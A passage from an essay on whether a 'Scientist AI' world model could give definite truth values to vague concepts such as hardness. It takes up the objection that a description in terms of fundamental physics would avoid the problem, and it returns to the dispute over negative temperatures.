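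Seeing a word in many contexts may even make the problem harder to detect. Most texts about hardness are written within one field, so the writer has no reason to mention the test. A model trained on them can write fluently about steel and about rubber without having learned what connects the two, and it will write just as fluently when asked about a material in between. The experiment with plastics would help show how well current models detect this gap.

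### Whether more fundamental physics avoids the problem

The other objection is that a sufficiently advanced system would not need words like "hard". It could describe the ceramic by its atoms and the forces or quantum states that hold them together, and treat every question about the ceramic as a question about those. Each statement in this vocabulary might have a definite truth value, as Scientist AI requires.

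Computing power is one obstacle, as the 2025 paper's remarks on chemistry and quantum physics show. The system would have to use simplified descriptions that each hold only over a limited range, as the gunner does with the cannonball.

If the calculation were possible, though, the system could predict the outcome of every hardness test on the ceramic, work out where each test stops being reliable, and find interpretations of the question that no engineer had considered. That would greatly improve the second and third remedies, and it is the strongest reason to want more physics in a world model. But the question "is it harder than diamond?" doesn't mention atoms, so the system would still have to work out how the question relates to them. The dispute about negative temperatures was also about how to connect a concept to the physics, since both sides could count the states of the inverted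 spins exactly.
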